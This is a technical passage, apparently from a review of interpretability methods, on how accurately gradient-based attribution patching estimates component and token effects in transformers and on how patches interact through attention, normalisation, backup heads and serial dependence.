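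The ratio of the correction to the original score, $|H_{ii}|/(2|g_i|)$, indicates how reliable the gradient score is. When the ratio is much smaller than 1, the gradient score is probably close to the isolated effect. When it is near 1, the correction is about as large as the score and may reverse its sign. Zhang and Wang flagged components with a ratio above 0.3, which made up 40 percent of 3,600 components in Pythia-410M. These included 89 percent of the components whose error exceeded 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had an error that large.

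They suggest computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2, this gave 97 percent of the full improvement with 28 percent of the computation. But the reliability score contains the same $H_{ii}$ as the correction, so once the score has been computed for a candidate, correcting that candidate takes almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which candidates need a more computationally intensive correction.

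The table gives the median errors that Zhang and Wang found before and after adding the second-order term.

| What they patched | Model | Gradient score | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-head outputs | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention-head outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention-head outputs | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neuron inputs | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
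| Neuron outputs | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The residual-stream rows matter most for token attribution, because these patches replace the whole activation at a position. Their errors are roughly eight to eleven times those of single heads in the same models. The patch's layer may matter too. In GPT-2, curvature along the patch's path changed fastest for patches in the first layer and slowest for those in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. Patches to input embeddings are often large and pass through every layer, so their errors may be at least as big, but these experiments did not test them.

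### Taking several steps

The second-order term can make an estimate worse when the patch is large. Suppose that applying a fraction $t$ of a patch changes the metric by $1 - e^{-3t}$, so the full patch has an effect of 0.95. The slope at the base run is 3 and the second derivative is −9, so the gradient score is 3 and the corrected score is $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$. The correction rightly lowers the score, but by too much. The error grows from 2.05 to 2.45, and the corrected score has the wrong sign.

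Zhang and Wang avoid this by dividing the patch into $K$ equal steps. At the start of each step, they recompute the gradient and the second derivative and use them to estimate the change over that step. They then add up these estimates. In the example, five steps give 0.88, close to the true 0.95. Under their smoothness assumption, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

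Integrated gradients is an older method that also follows the patch along its path but uses only first derivatives. Applied to one component at a time, it rests on the identity

$$\Delta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t\,v_i)\,dt,$$

which says that the isolated effect equals the average slope along the path. The method approximates this average with gradients at several points, while all other candidates stay at their base values.

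### Results by model

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric. Their tasks were the name task (known as indirect-object identification), factual completions, and a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

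| Model and task | Gradient score | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
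| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

On the name task, five steps removed more than 80 percent of the error in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps reduced it to 18.03 percent, only a little below the plain gradient's 22.34 percent.

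The second derivatives add little over plain gradients taken at several points. With equal compute, five correction steps and ten-point integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction steps were better on the other two.

The factual results are harder to explain. Both methods should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B they remain 40 to 64 percent away from it. They also agree with each other to within about half a percentage point, which would be unlikely for two such different approximations if the remaining error came from curvature. It seems more likely that the path they followed did not match the patch used for the measurement.

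Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated tokens. Its measured effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but the gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the head. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking, with the rank correlation going from 0.568 to 0.567, but it raised the share of the true top ten that the method found from 80 to 90 percent.

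### One product for all candidates

Correcting the estimate separately for each candidate takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more compute than the single patched forward pass that would measure the isolated effect exactly. Integrated gradients with ten points takes even more, at ten forward and ten backward passes per candidate. These methods save compute only if one calculation can cover many candidates, as the original gradient does.

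Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation in which one Hessian-vector product covers all the patches at once and each component's correction comes from its own part of the result. But the part for candidate $i$ is

$$H_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij},$$

which includes the pair terms with every other candidate. It equals the correction for an isolated effect only if those pair terms are negligible or cancel.

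Zhang and colleagues measured the size of these terms in Qwen3-8B on the name task. For each attention head, they divided the combined size of its pair terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the size of its diagonal term. The median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77.2 with all 1,152.

Random signs can remove the pair terms on average. The method multiplies each patch by +1 or −1 at random before taking the product, multiplies each candidate's result by the same sign, and averages over many draws. The noise falls with the square root of the number of draws. At a ratio of 77.2, reducing the noise to the size of the diagonal term would take about $77.2^2$, or 6,000, products, which is more than computing all 1,152 diagonal terms separately would take.

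### Measuring a few effects and correcting the rest

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, makes better use of exact measurements. It relies on many gradient scores on the same prompt often being wrong in the same direction. In 43 to 51 percent of cases in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the single-patch errors in a layer had the same sign. A few measurements can therefore reveal an offset that applies to many other candidates.

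For each prompt and layer, the method measures 256 of the 14,336 neurons. It first sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores and measures eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total. It then adds the median error of this sample to the score of every unmeasured neuron. It uses the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same runtime only on measuring the largest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17.4 percent on the name task, 26.2 percent on factual completion and 19.9 percent on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 17.5 percent on Qwen3-32B.

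The sample used to calculate the offset has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used the 256 neurons with the largest scores, the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks and fell by only 3 percent on the third.

They also compared Guided-AP with derivative-based corrections on a smaller set of prompts. The errors below are for the name task and are given as a percentage of the total size of the measured effects.

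| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Measure the largest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP*, then measure the largest scores | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One correction step on 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five correction steps on 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points, on 256 neurons | 1.313% | 147.10 |
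| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Measure every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

Measuring all 14,336 neurons took less time than correcting 256 of them in five steps. The derivative methods could not have reduced the total error much here, because more than 14,000 neurons kept their original scores. Even so, they were slightly less accurate than measuring the neurons with the largest scores and took at least seven times as long.

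A method can reduce the average error without improving the ranking. Guided-AP adds the same number to every unmeasured score, so the order of those scores from most negative to most positive stays the same. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method of measuring the largest scores found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates for the many neurons with smaller effects.

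Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads on 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average score on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models, but on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 percent. They had chosen to measure heads with large scores, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

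### The gradient at the midpoint of a patch

If the slope changes at a constant rate along the patch, its average equals its value halfway through. In $F = t_1 + t_1^2 + t_2$, the midpoint slope for patch 1 is 2, which is exactly the isolated effect.

To see why this works in general, expand both the isolated effect and the midpoint slope around the base run, with $F'''$ as the third derivative along patch $i$:

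$$\Delta_i = g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii} + \tfrac{1}{6}F''' + \dots, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}v_i\right) = g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii} + \tfrac{1}{8}F''' + \dots$$

The midpoint gradient and the patch's effect have the same second-order term, so the midpoint gradient includes the correction without any second derivatives. The remaining error is about $F'''/24$, which can still be large for a large patch. In the example with $1 - e^{-3t}$, the effect is 0.95 and the gradient score is 3. The midpoint slope is 0.67, which is much closer but still about 30 percent too low.

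Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested this error pattern in models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They patched the last layer's activation at the final position. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after this activation, so replacing it with its source value gives exactly the source run's output. The true effect is therefore the difference between the two runs' metrics.

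Most of their test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions, with the base and source runs swapped. Averaging the ordinary gradient scores over the two directions amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path, which cancels the second-order error, as the midpoint gradient does. The remaining third-order errors are $F'''/24$ for the midpoint and $-F'''/12$ for the average of the two ends, so the midpoint error should be half as large and have the opposite sign.

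The errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, and the median ratio was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded Gemma-2-9B from these counts after seeing the results. That model limits its final logits with an extra nonlinear function and fitted the theory less well. On test sets with only one direction, the midpoint should be more accurate, but in one task in each Llama model the gradient at the base run came significantly closer. The result is strong evidence for the formula near the output, where little of the network remains. The test does not cover patches in early layers, which pass through many more nonlinear steps.

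The midpoint has the same drawback as the other corrections when there are many candidates to score. Each candidate's isolated effect has its own midpoint, with that patch half applied and all others absent, so each needs its own forward and backward pass. A single run with every patch half applied would take less compute, but its gradient for candidate $i$ would also include half of each pair term $H_{ij}$.

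### From isolated effects to sets

Zhang and Wang also tested whether better estimates of isolated effects lead to better sets of components, and found that they usually did. They used the public benchmark MIB, which keeps the highest-scoring connections in a model and measures how much of its behaviour survives. In five of six combinations of model and task, five correction steps beat both the plain gradient and integration along a joint path on the benchmark's two measures. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, the set chosen with five correction steps deviated more from the full model's behaviour than the set chosen with the plain gradient (0.0544 against 0.0445).

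Measuring the pair terms as well would take $n$ Hessian-vector products for $n$ components, because one product along patch $j$ gives $H_{ij}$ for every $i$. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take on the order of $n^2$, but even $n$ is large for a long prompt. They state that their correction improves the estimates for individual components but does not show whether a set of components is complete or contains unnecessary members. Zhang and colleagues state a similar limit on their own estimates.

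## Why patches interact inside a transformer, and by how much

Two patches interact when both affect the input to the same nonlinear operation. If everything between the patches and the metric were linear, their isolated effects would add. Every transformer layer has nonlinear operations: the softmax in attention, the normalisation before each block, and the activation functions in the MLPs. Heads in different layers can also interact, because a later head may compensate for a patched one or depend on its output.

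### Softmax attention

An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads, so any weight one position loses goes to the others. Suppose a head assigns scores of 5, 5 and 0 to three tokens. The softmax gives the first two a weight of $e^5/(2e^5+1) = 0.4983$ each, or 0.9966 together. Masking one of them, which sets its score to minus infinity, raises the other's weight to $e^5/(e^5+1) = 0.9933$. Masking both leaves all the weight on the third token.

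Now suppose the first two tokens carry the same information, each with a value of 1, and the third has a value of 0. The head outputs the weighted average of these values.

| Masked | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4983 | 0.4983 | 0.0034 | 0.9966 | |
| Token 1 | 0 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | −0.0033 |
| Token 2 | 0.9933 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | −0.0033 |
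| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.9966 |

The isolated effects add up to −0.0067 and the joint effect is −0.9966, so the interaction is −0.990. The tokens are redundant and the patches are complementary, as with the words of a long French sentence.

The gradient doesn't capture this either. The slope of the head's output $o$ with respect to token $j$'s score is $s_j(V_j - o)$, where $s_j$ is the weight on the token and $V_j$ is its value. For each of the first two tokens this is $0.4983 \times 0.0034 = 0.0017$. A gradient estimate needs a finite change in the token's score, so the patch here lowers the score from 5 to 0 instead of masking the token. The gradient predicts a change in output of −0.0084 for each patch and −0.017 for both. The true changes are −0.0033 for either patch alone and −0.330 for both, so nearly all the error in the joint prediction is interaction. The pair term $H_{12}$ at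 the base run has the right sign, but at −0.042 it is about an eighth of the true interaction of −0.323.

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, call this effect attention self-repair. They show that the gradient with respect to each score is close to zero whenever all the strongly attended positions contribute about equally to the output. The values at those positions only have to agree in the direction that affects the output.

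They looked for the effect in trained models by selecting attention patterns in which several positions contributed substantially, then removing the two largest scores separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured these effects at the attention layer, using fixed gradients for the rest of the network, so that later components could not compensate. The experiment therefore isolates the mechanism but doesn't show how much it changes the model's final output. It is also weak evidence of how often the effect occurs across all attention patterns, since they had selected the ones where it was most likely.

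Their method, GIM, changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and evens out the weights. In the example above, this would make the slope at least five times larger. GIM also treats the normalisation factor as a constant and divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two quantities.

One test removes the top-ranked tokens cumulatively and averages the fall in the output. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69 on this test for Llama-3.2 1B, while the plain gradient scored 0.18. Yet Zhang and Wang found that GIM usually predicted isolated effects less accurately than the plain gradient. These results are compatible because cumulative removal measures joint effects, and GIM is designed to give redundant tokens scores larger than their isolated effects.

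Edin and colleagues defend this choice with the example of two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Either shot would have killed him, so neither soldier alone changed the outcome, but both are responsible. They would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after another is removed. However, they could not establish that the results improved because they had corrected for self-repair, since changing the temperature also alters the gradient in other ways. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the rankings worse.

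### Normalisation and saturation

Normalisation divides the residual stream vector by its length, up to a constant. Some models also subtract the mean, which this example ignores. Suppose two components each add 1.5 to the direction that the metric measures, and the rest of the vector has length 4. After normalisation, the metric is $3/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.6$.

Removing one component halves the signal but also shortens the vector, so the metric falls to $1.5/\sqrt{1.5^2+4^2} = 0.351$, a change of −0.249 instead of the −0.3 that halving the metric would give. Removing both components changes the metric by −0.6, so the interaction is −0.102. Normalisation partly offsets the first removal, but after the second there is no signal left to rescale. A patch can also change the metric without affecting the direction the metric measures, since removing everything else in the vector raises the normalised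 value from 0.6 to 1. Edin and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda that found this kind of rescaling in trained models.

Activation functions can produce interactions of either sign. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ outputs 0.5 when both inputs equal 1. Removing either input lowers the output to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The isolated effects add up to −1 but the joint effect is −0.5, so the patches are redundant. A neuron that either input alone can drive to its maximum behaves in the opposite way, because its output falls only when both inputs are removed.

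The metric can saturate as well. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 6, and two sentences in the prompt contribute 3 each. Removing either sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. In probabilities, the isolated effects add up to −0.09, but the joint effect is −0.50. In log-odds, the isolated effects are −3 each and the joint effect is −6, so the interaction is zero. Some interactions therefore come from the choice of metric and disappear on another scale.

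### Backup components and serial dependence

The best measurements of interactions between heads come from GPT-2 small on the name task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompts as base runs. The source runs kept the same wording but used different names, none repeated, so they gave no clue to the correct answer. The figures below show how much the logit difference falls when patches replace heads' outputs at every position. A positive interaction means the patches together lower the logit difference by more than the sum of their isolated effects.

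Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and found eight "backup" heads by knocking out the name movers. Patching one of the backups, head 2 in layer 10, lowers the logit difference by 0.05 on its own, but by a further 0.31 once the three name movers are patched. Its interaction with the name movers is therefore +0.26. Another backup, head 2 in layer 11, shifts the logit difference toward the wrong name by 0.36 in the intact model, but toward the correct name by 0.24 after the name movers are patched.

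Heads labelled "backup" do not reliably behave this way. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads as similar to name movers, but three of those four have nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are patched, with interactions of at most 0.02 in size.

MLPs can also compensate for one another. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of GPT-2's MLPs with averages. Replacing MLP 1 (counting layers from 0) lowered the metric by 0.374 and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

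A related effect comes from attention heads and MLP neurons that suppress signals written by earlier layers. Edin and colleagues cite several studies that found such components. A patch that removes one of these signals also reduces the suppression, so the output changes less than the signal's size would suggest.

Serial dependence usually produces interactions of the opposite sign. If a later head uses information from an earlier head, patching the earlier one removes much of the later one's contribution. In the name task, early heads detect that a name occurs twice, and four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for all 36 pairs of one early head and one S-inhibition head, and every one was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503.

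The largest interaction was between head 5 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 8. Patching them separately lowered the logit difference by 1.08 and 1.21, but patching both lowered it by only 1.79. Anyone who ranked heads by their isolated effects would choose both, and adding those effects would overestimate the combined effect by more than a quarter.

The sign of an interaction does not by itself identify the mechanism. GPT-2 also has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the correct name's logit. Much of this effect depends on the S-inhibition heads. Patching one of those, head 6 in layer 8, shrinks the effect of one negative name mover from −1.25 to −0.62. This is also a serial dependence, but the interaction is positive (+0.63) because the later head's effect is negative.

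### From pairs to every subset of heads

Writing $F(v_R)$ for the metric when the patches in $R$ are in place, the decomposition into isolated effects and group interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove is

$$F(v_S) - F(0) = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \geq 2}} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} F(v_R).$$

For a group of three, the definition gives

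$$I(123) = F(v_{123}) - F(v_{12}) - F(v_{13}) - F(v_{23}) + F(v_1) + F(v_2) + F(v_3) - F(0).$$

The proof works by counting how often each run appears when all these terms are added. A run with some of the patches in $S$ in place and $k \ge 1$ missing appears once for every group that contains all the patches in place, with a sign that alternates with the group's size. These signs add up to $(1-1)^k = 0$, so the run cancels. Only the fully patched run and the base run remain, and their difference is the joint effect.

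Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads. If we treat the circuit as one patch and the remaining 118 heads as another, there is only one interaction between patches.

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |
| Interaction between the two groups | −2.52 |

Patching every head does less damage than patching the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Patching the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also patched. Measuring the effect of these heads in isolation would therefore give the wrong sign for their effect once the circuit is patched.

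Within the circuit, the sum of the isolated effects is much closer to the joint effect. The isolated effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list for the 26 heads add up to 5.66, compared with a joint effect of 4.75, so the interactions inside the circuit total only −0.91. This total is small because much larger terms partly cancel. The 36 serial interactions described above add up to −3.49, while the eight pairs of S-inhibition heads and negative name movers add up to +2.62.

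### Distance, curvature and close prompt pairs

Even a single patched head interacts with parts of the network that the patch leaves alone. Its output joins the residual stream, which also carries what earlier layers and the other heads in its layer have written. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other routes the bypass. Changing the prompt changes both the head's output, by $\delta_M$, and the bypass, by $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the metric as a function of the residual stream $z$. The interaction between the two changes is

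$$\Psi(z + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z + \delta_M) - \Psi(z + \delta_B) + \Psi(z).$$

Like the interaction of any two patches, this equals an averaged mixed second derivative. Here it is $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$, where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the parallelogram between the four points. It follows that

$$|\text{interaction}| \leq \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

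where the maximum is over the same parallelogram. An interaction can therefore be large only if both changes are large or the metric curves sharply. The same bound covers two token patches if $z$ lists all the embeddings and the two changes are $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$.

For the name mover in layer 9 with the largest effect, the interaction with the bypass is −2.28. Patching this head's activation from the original prompt into the run with different names raises the logit difference by 2.58. Patching in the reverse direction lowers it by only 0.29.

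The bound also explains why close prompt pairs produce smaller interactions, since both changes are small. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by their effects in each patching direction. Without interactions, the two rankings would be identical. The table gives their rank correlation in GPT-2 small.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
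| Name task | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Name task | New names replace all the old ones, with no repetition | 0.509 |
| Greater-than | The year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |

The two name-task rows are the best evidence because they use the same model and task and differ only in the source prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the prompts with new names was just 0.15. The greater-than row shows that a small change in wording does not guarantee a high correlation, because the correlation depends on how far the activations move.

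In a more direct test, the researchers gradually moved six heads' activations towards their source values. The interaction with the bypass grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This fits the bound, because $\delta_M$ grew while $\delta_B$ stayed fixed.

However, a closer source prompt makes additivity more accurate partly by leaving some of the computation unchanged, so ranking heads by their isolated effects can miss heads involved in that computation. When the names only swap roles, a name still occurs twice in both prompts, so many heads that detect the repetition change little. All four "induction" heads, which help detect it, then rank outside the top 26. With new names, one of them ranks second.

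Two patches don't interact if the network after them is linear, or if separate parts of it process the two changes and the metric adds the results. Transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr come close to the second case, because each program variable has its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that no component they tested interacted with the bypass by more than $10^{-5}$. Researchers often test attribution methods on these models, and methods that assume additivity may do better there than on trained language models.

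### Predicting joint ablations of components with a sum

An additive model's coefficients can come from isolated effects or from a fit to runs with many components removed. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) compares the two approaches in image classifiers. Its method, COAR, sets random subsets of a network's components to zero, records the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and fits one coefficient per component by linear regression. The components are convolutional filters or rows of weight matrices. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured margins for new random subsets.

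| Model | Share of components removed | COAR | Isolated effects | Gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

All three columns are predictions from sums, so they differ only in their coefficients. The gap between gradient scores and isolated effects comes from single-patch errors. The gap between isolated effects and COAR exists because a component's effect in an intact network differs from its average effect when other components are missing. With 10 percent of ResNet-50's components removed, exact isolated effects barely predict the result, while the fitted sum still has a correlation of 0.48 with it.

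A good fit from an additive model therefore does not mean that isolated effects add up. Fitting also takes far more computation than measuring isolated effects. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 to 200,000 ablated networks per setup. All the correlations, including COAR's, fall as they remove more components. Part of COAR's fall may come from testing it on larger subsets than it was fitted to.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared additive models of attention heads' effects with models that include interactions. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time and measuring accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of those heads left in place. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Using interactions to choose which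 heads to keep also gave higher accuracy on new questions than using an additive model. But accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so some of these interactions may come from the metric.

### Words and sentences in a prompt

Evidence about heads does not carry over directly to tokens. Token patches cannot feed into one another, but they can interact in every later layer, and the meaning of one word often depends on another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a positive review into a negative one. An additive explanation gives both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it.

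To measure such effects, they masked random subsets of a prompt's words or sentences and recorded each output. They then fitted three models of increasing complexity: an additive one, one that adds all pairs, and SPEX, which searches for a small number of important groups of any size. The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) each model explained on new random masks. A dash marks prompts with too many pairs to fit.

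| Task | Parts of the prompt | Additive | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film-review sentiment | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film-review sentiment | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles) | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
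| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The sentiment results come from DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the others from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Additivity holds best for the sentiment of short reviews, where many words push the score up or down independently, and much less well when the answer requires combining facts.

SPEX describes the output as a sum of parity terms, one for each group of words. A term's sign flips whenever the mask adds or removes a member of its group. These terms are uncorrelated over random masks, so any variance that the best additive model fails to explain must come from interactions. For the shortest HotpotQA prompts, interactions account for about 62 percent of the variance, with 25 percentage points from pairs and 37 from groups of three or more sentences. In one longer example with 128 sentences,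 the strongest three-sentence interaction that Kang and colleagues found was between the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

These percentages come from prompts in which a random mask removed about half the words on average. A word's additive coefficient is therefore its average effect when about half the other words are missing, not the effect of removing only that word from the full prompt. Two patches in an otherwise intact prompt may interact much more or much less than the table indicates.

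Searching for interactions is practical only if few of them matter. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 parity terms were enough to reproduce the predictions of a much larger fitted model, even for reviews of several hundred words. The important groups also tended to be nested. When one member was removed from a group among the largest terms, the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80 percent of the time, on average, across 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Their method uses this pattern by fitting decision trees, which build up combinations one feature at a time. It needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy.

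The nesting doesn't show that each member of an important group has a large isolated effect, so a ranking by isolated effects could miss them. Suppose an answer survives as long as either of two sentences is present. Removing one from the full prompt changes nothing, so both isolated effects are zero. But under random masks the other sentence is missing half the time, so each sentence has an average effect of one half. Both single-sentence terms are then large, and the pair looks perfectly nested even though both isolated effects are zero.

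*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports effects that are closer to additive. Its method removes random subsets of a context's sentences, measures the probability of the language model's original response each time, and fits an additive model to the log-odds of that probability. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article, and two of the sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and removing both changed the log-odds by close to the sum of their separate effects. Thirty-two runs were enough to fit the additive model.

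Two features of this setting favour additivity. First, even in long contexts, usually only a handful of sentences can change the probability of a response by a factor of two or more, so few pairs could interact strongly. Second, log-odds do not flatten near probabilities of 0 and 1, as probabilities do. Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of the answer for HotpotQA, which flattens as the probability approaches 1, and they asked for short answers, whose probability can be high. Some of the interaction they measured may therefore disappear in log-odds.

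Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe additive models as often quite faithful, and one of their main tests measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sentences. An additive model can score well on that test by ranking the sets correctly, even if its estimates of the effect sizes are wrong. Finding the best $k$ tokens also depends on order rather than size, but it requires the right order among the few sets with the largest effects, which a good average correlation over random sets doesn't guarantee.

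## How recomputing the gradient accounts for earlier patches

A one-shot ranking computes all its gradients on the unpatched base run, so its scores cannot reflect how one patch changes the effect of another. The recomputing method applies the best-scoring patch, computes a new gradient from the patched model, and rescores the remaining candidates before choosing the next patch. Each choice takes one forward and one backward pass, no matter how many candidates remain.

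### The algorithm

Let $S$ be the set of patches made so far, and let $a_i(S)$ be the activation of candidate $i$ when those patches are in place. To raise the metric as far as possible with $k$ patches:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save every $a'_i$. Start with $S$ empty.
2. Run the model forward on the base prompt with the patches in $S$ in place. Record the metric $F(v_S)$ and the activations $a_i(S)$ of the remaining candidates.
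3. Stop if $S$ contains $k$ patches, or if the measured effect $F(v_S) - F(0)$ has reached a chosen target.
4. Run backward from the metric to get the gradient at each remaining candidate.
5. Score each remaining candidate with $r_i(S) = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot (a'_i - a_i(S))$, using the gradient from the patched run.
6. Add the candidate with the highest score to $S$ and return to step 2.

In the first round $S$ is empty, so the scores are the ordinary gradient scores $g_i$. Lowering the metric instead means picking the patch with the lowest score each round. Picking the largest absolute score would mix patches that raise the metric with patches that lower it, and their effects could cancel. Exact greedy search follows the same loop but replaces the backward pass with one forward pass per remaining candidate.

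Step 5 updates both the gradient and the difference from the source run. The difference never changes for input tokens, but it can change for activations in several layers. In the earlier chain, which copies $a_1$ to $a_2$ and $a_3$ and outputs $a_2a_3$, patching $a_1$ already brings $a_2$ to its source value and makes the gradient with respect to $a_2$ equal to 2. Multiplying this gradient by the old difference of 1 gives $a_2$ a score of 2. The updated difference is 0, so the score becomes 0, which is correct if patches set activations to their source values. The old difference is correct only if patches add fixed shifts.

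Circuit research, which looks for the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour, already has iterative methods that account for earlier patches by measuring effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes automated circuit discovery, in which the algorithm works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal barely degrades the result. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a similar procedure, Iterative Patching, which sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers until it finds nothing more to remove.

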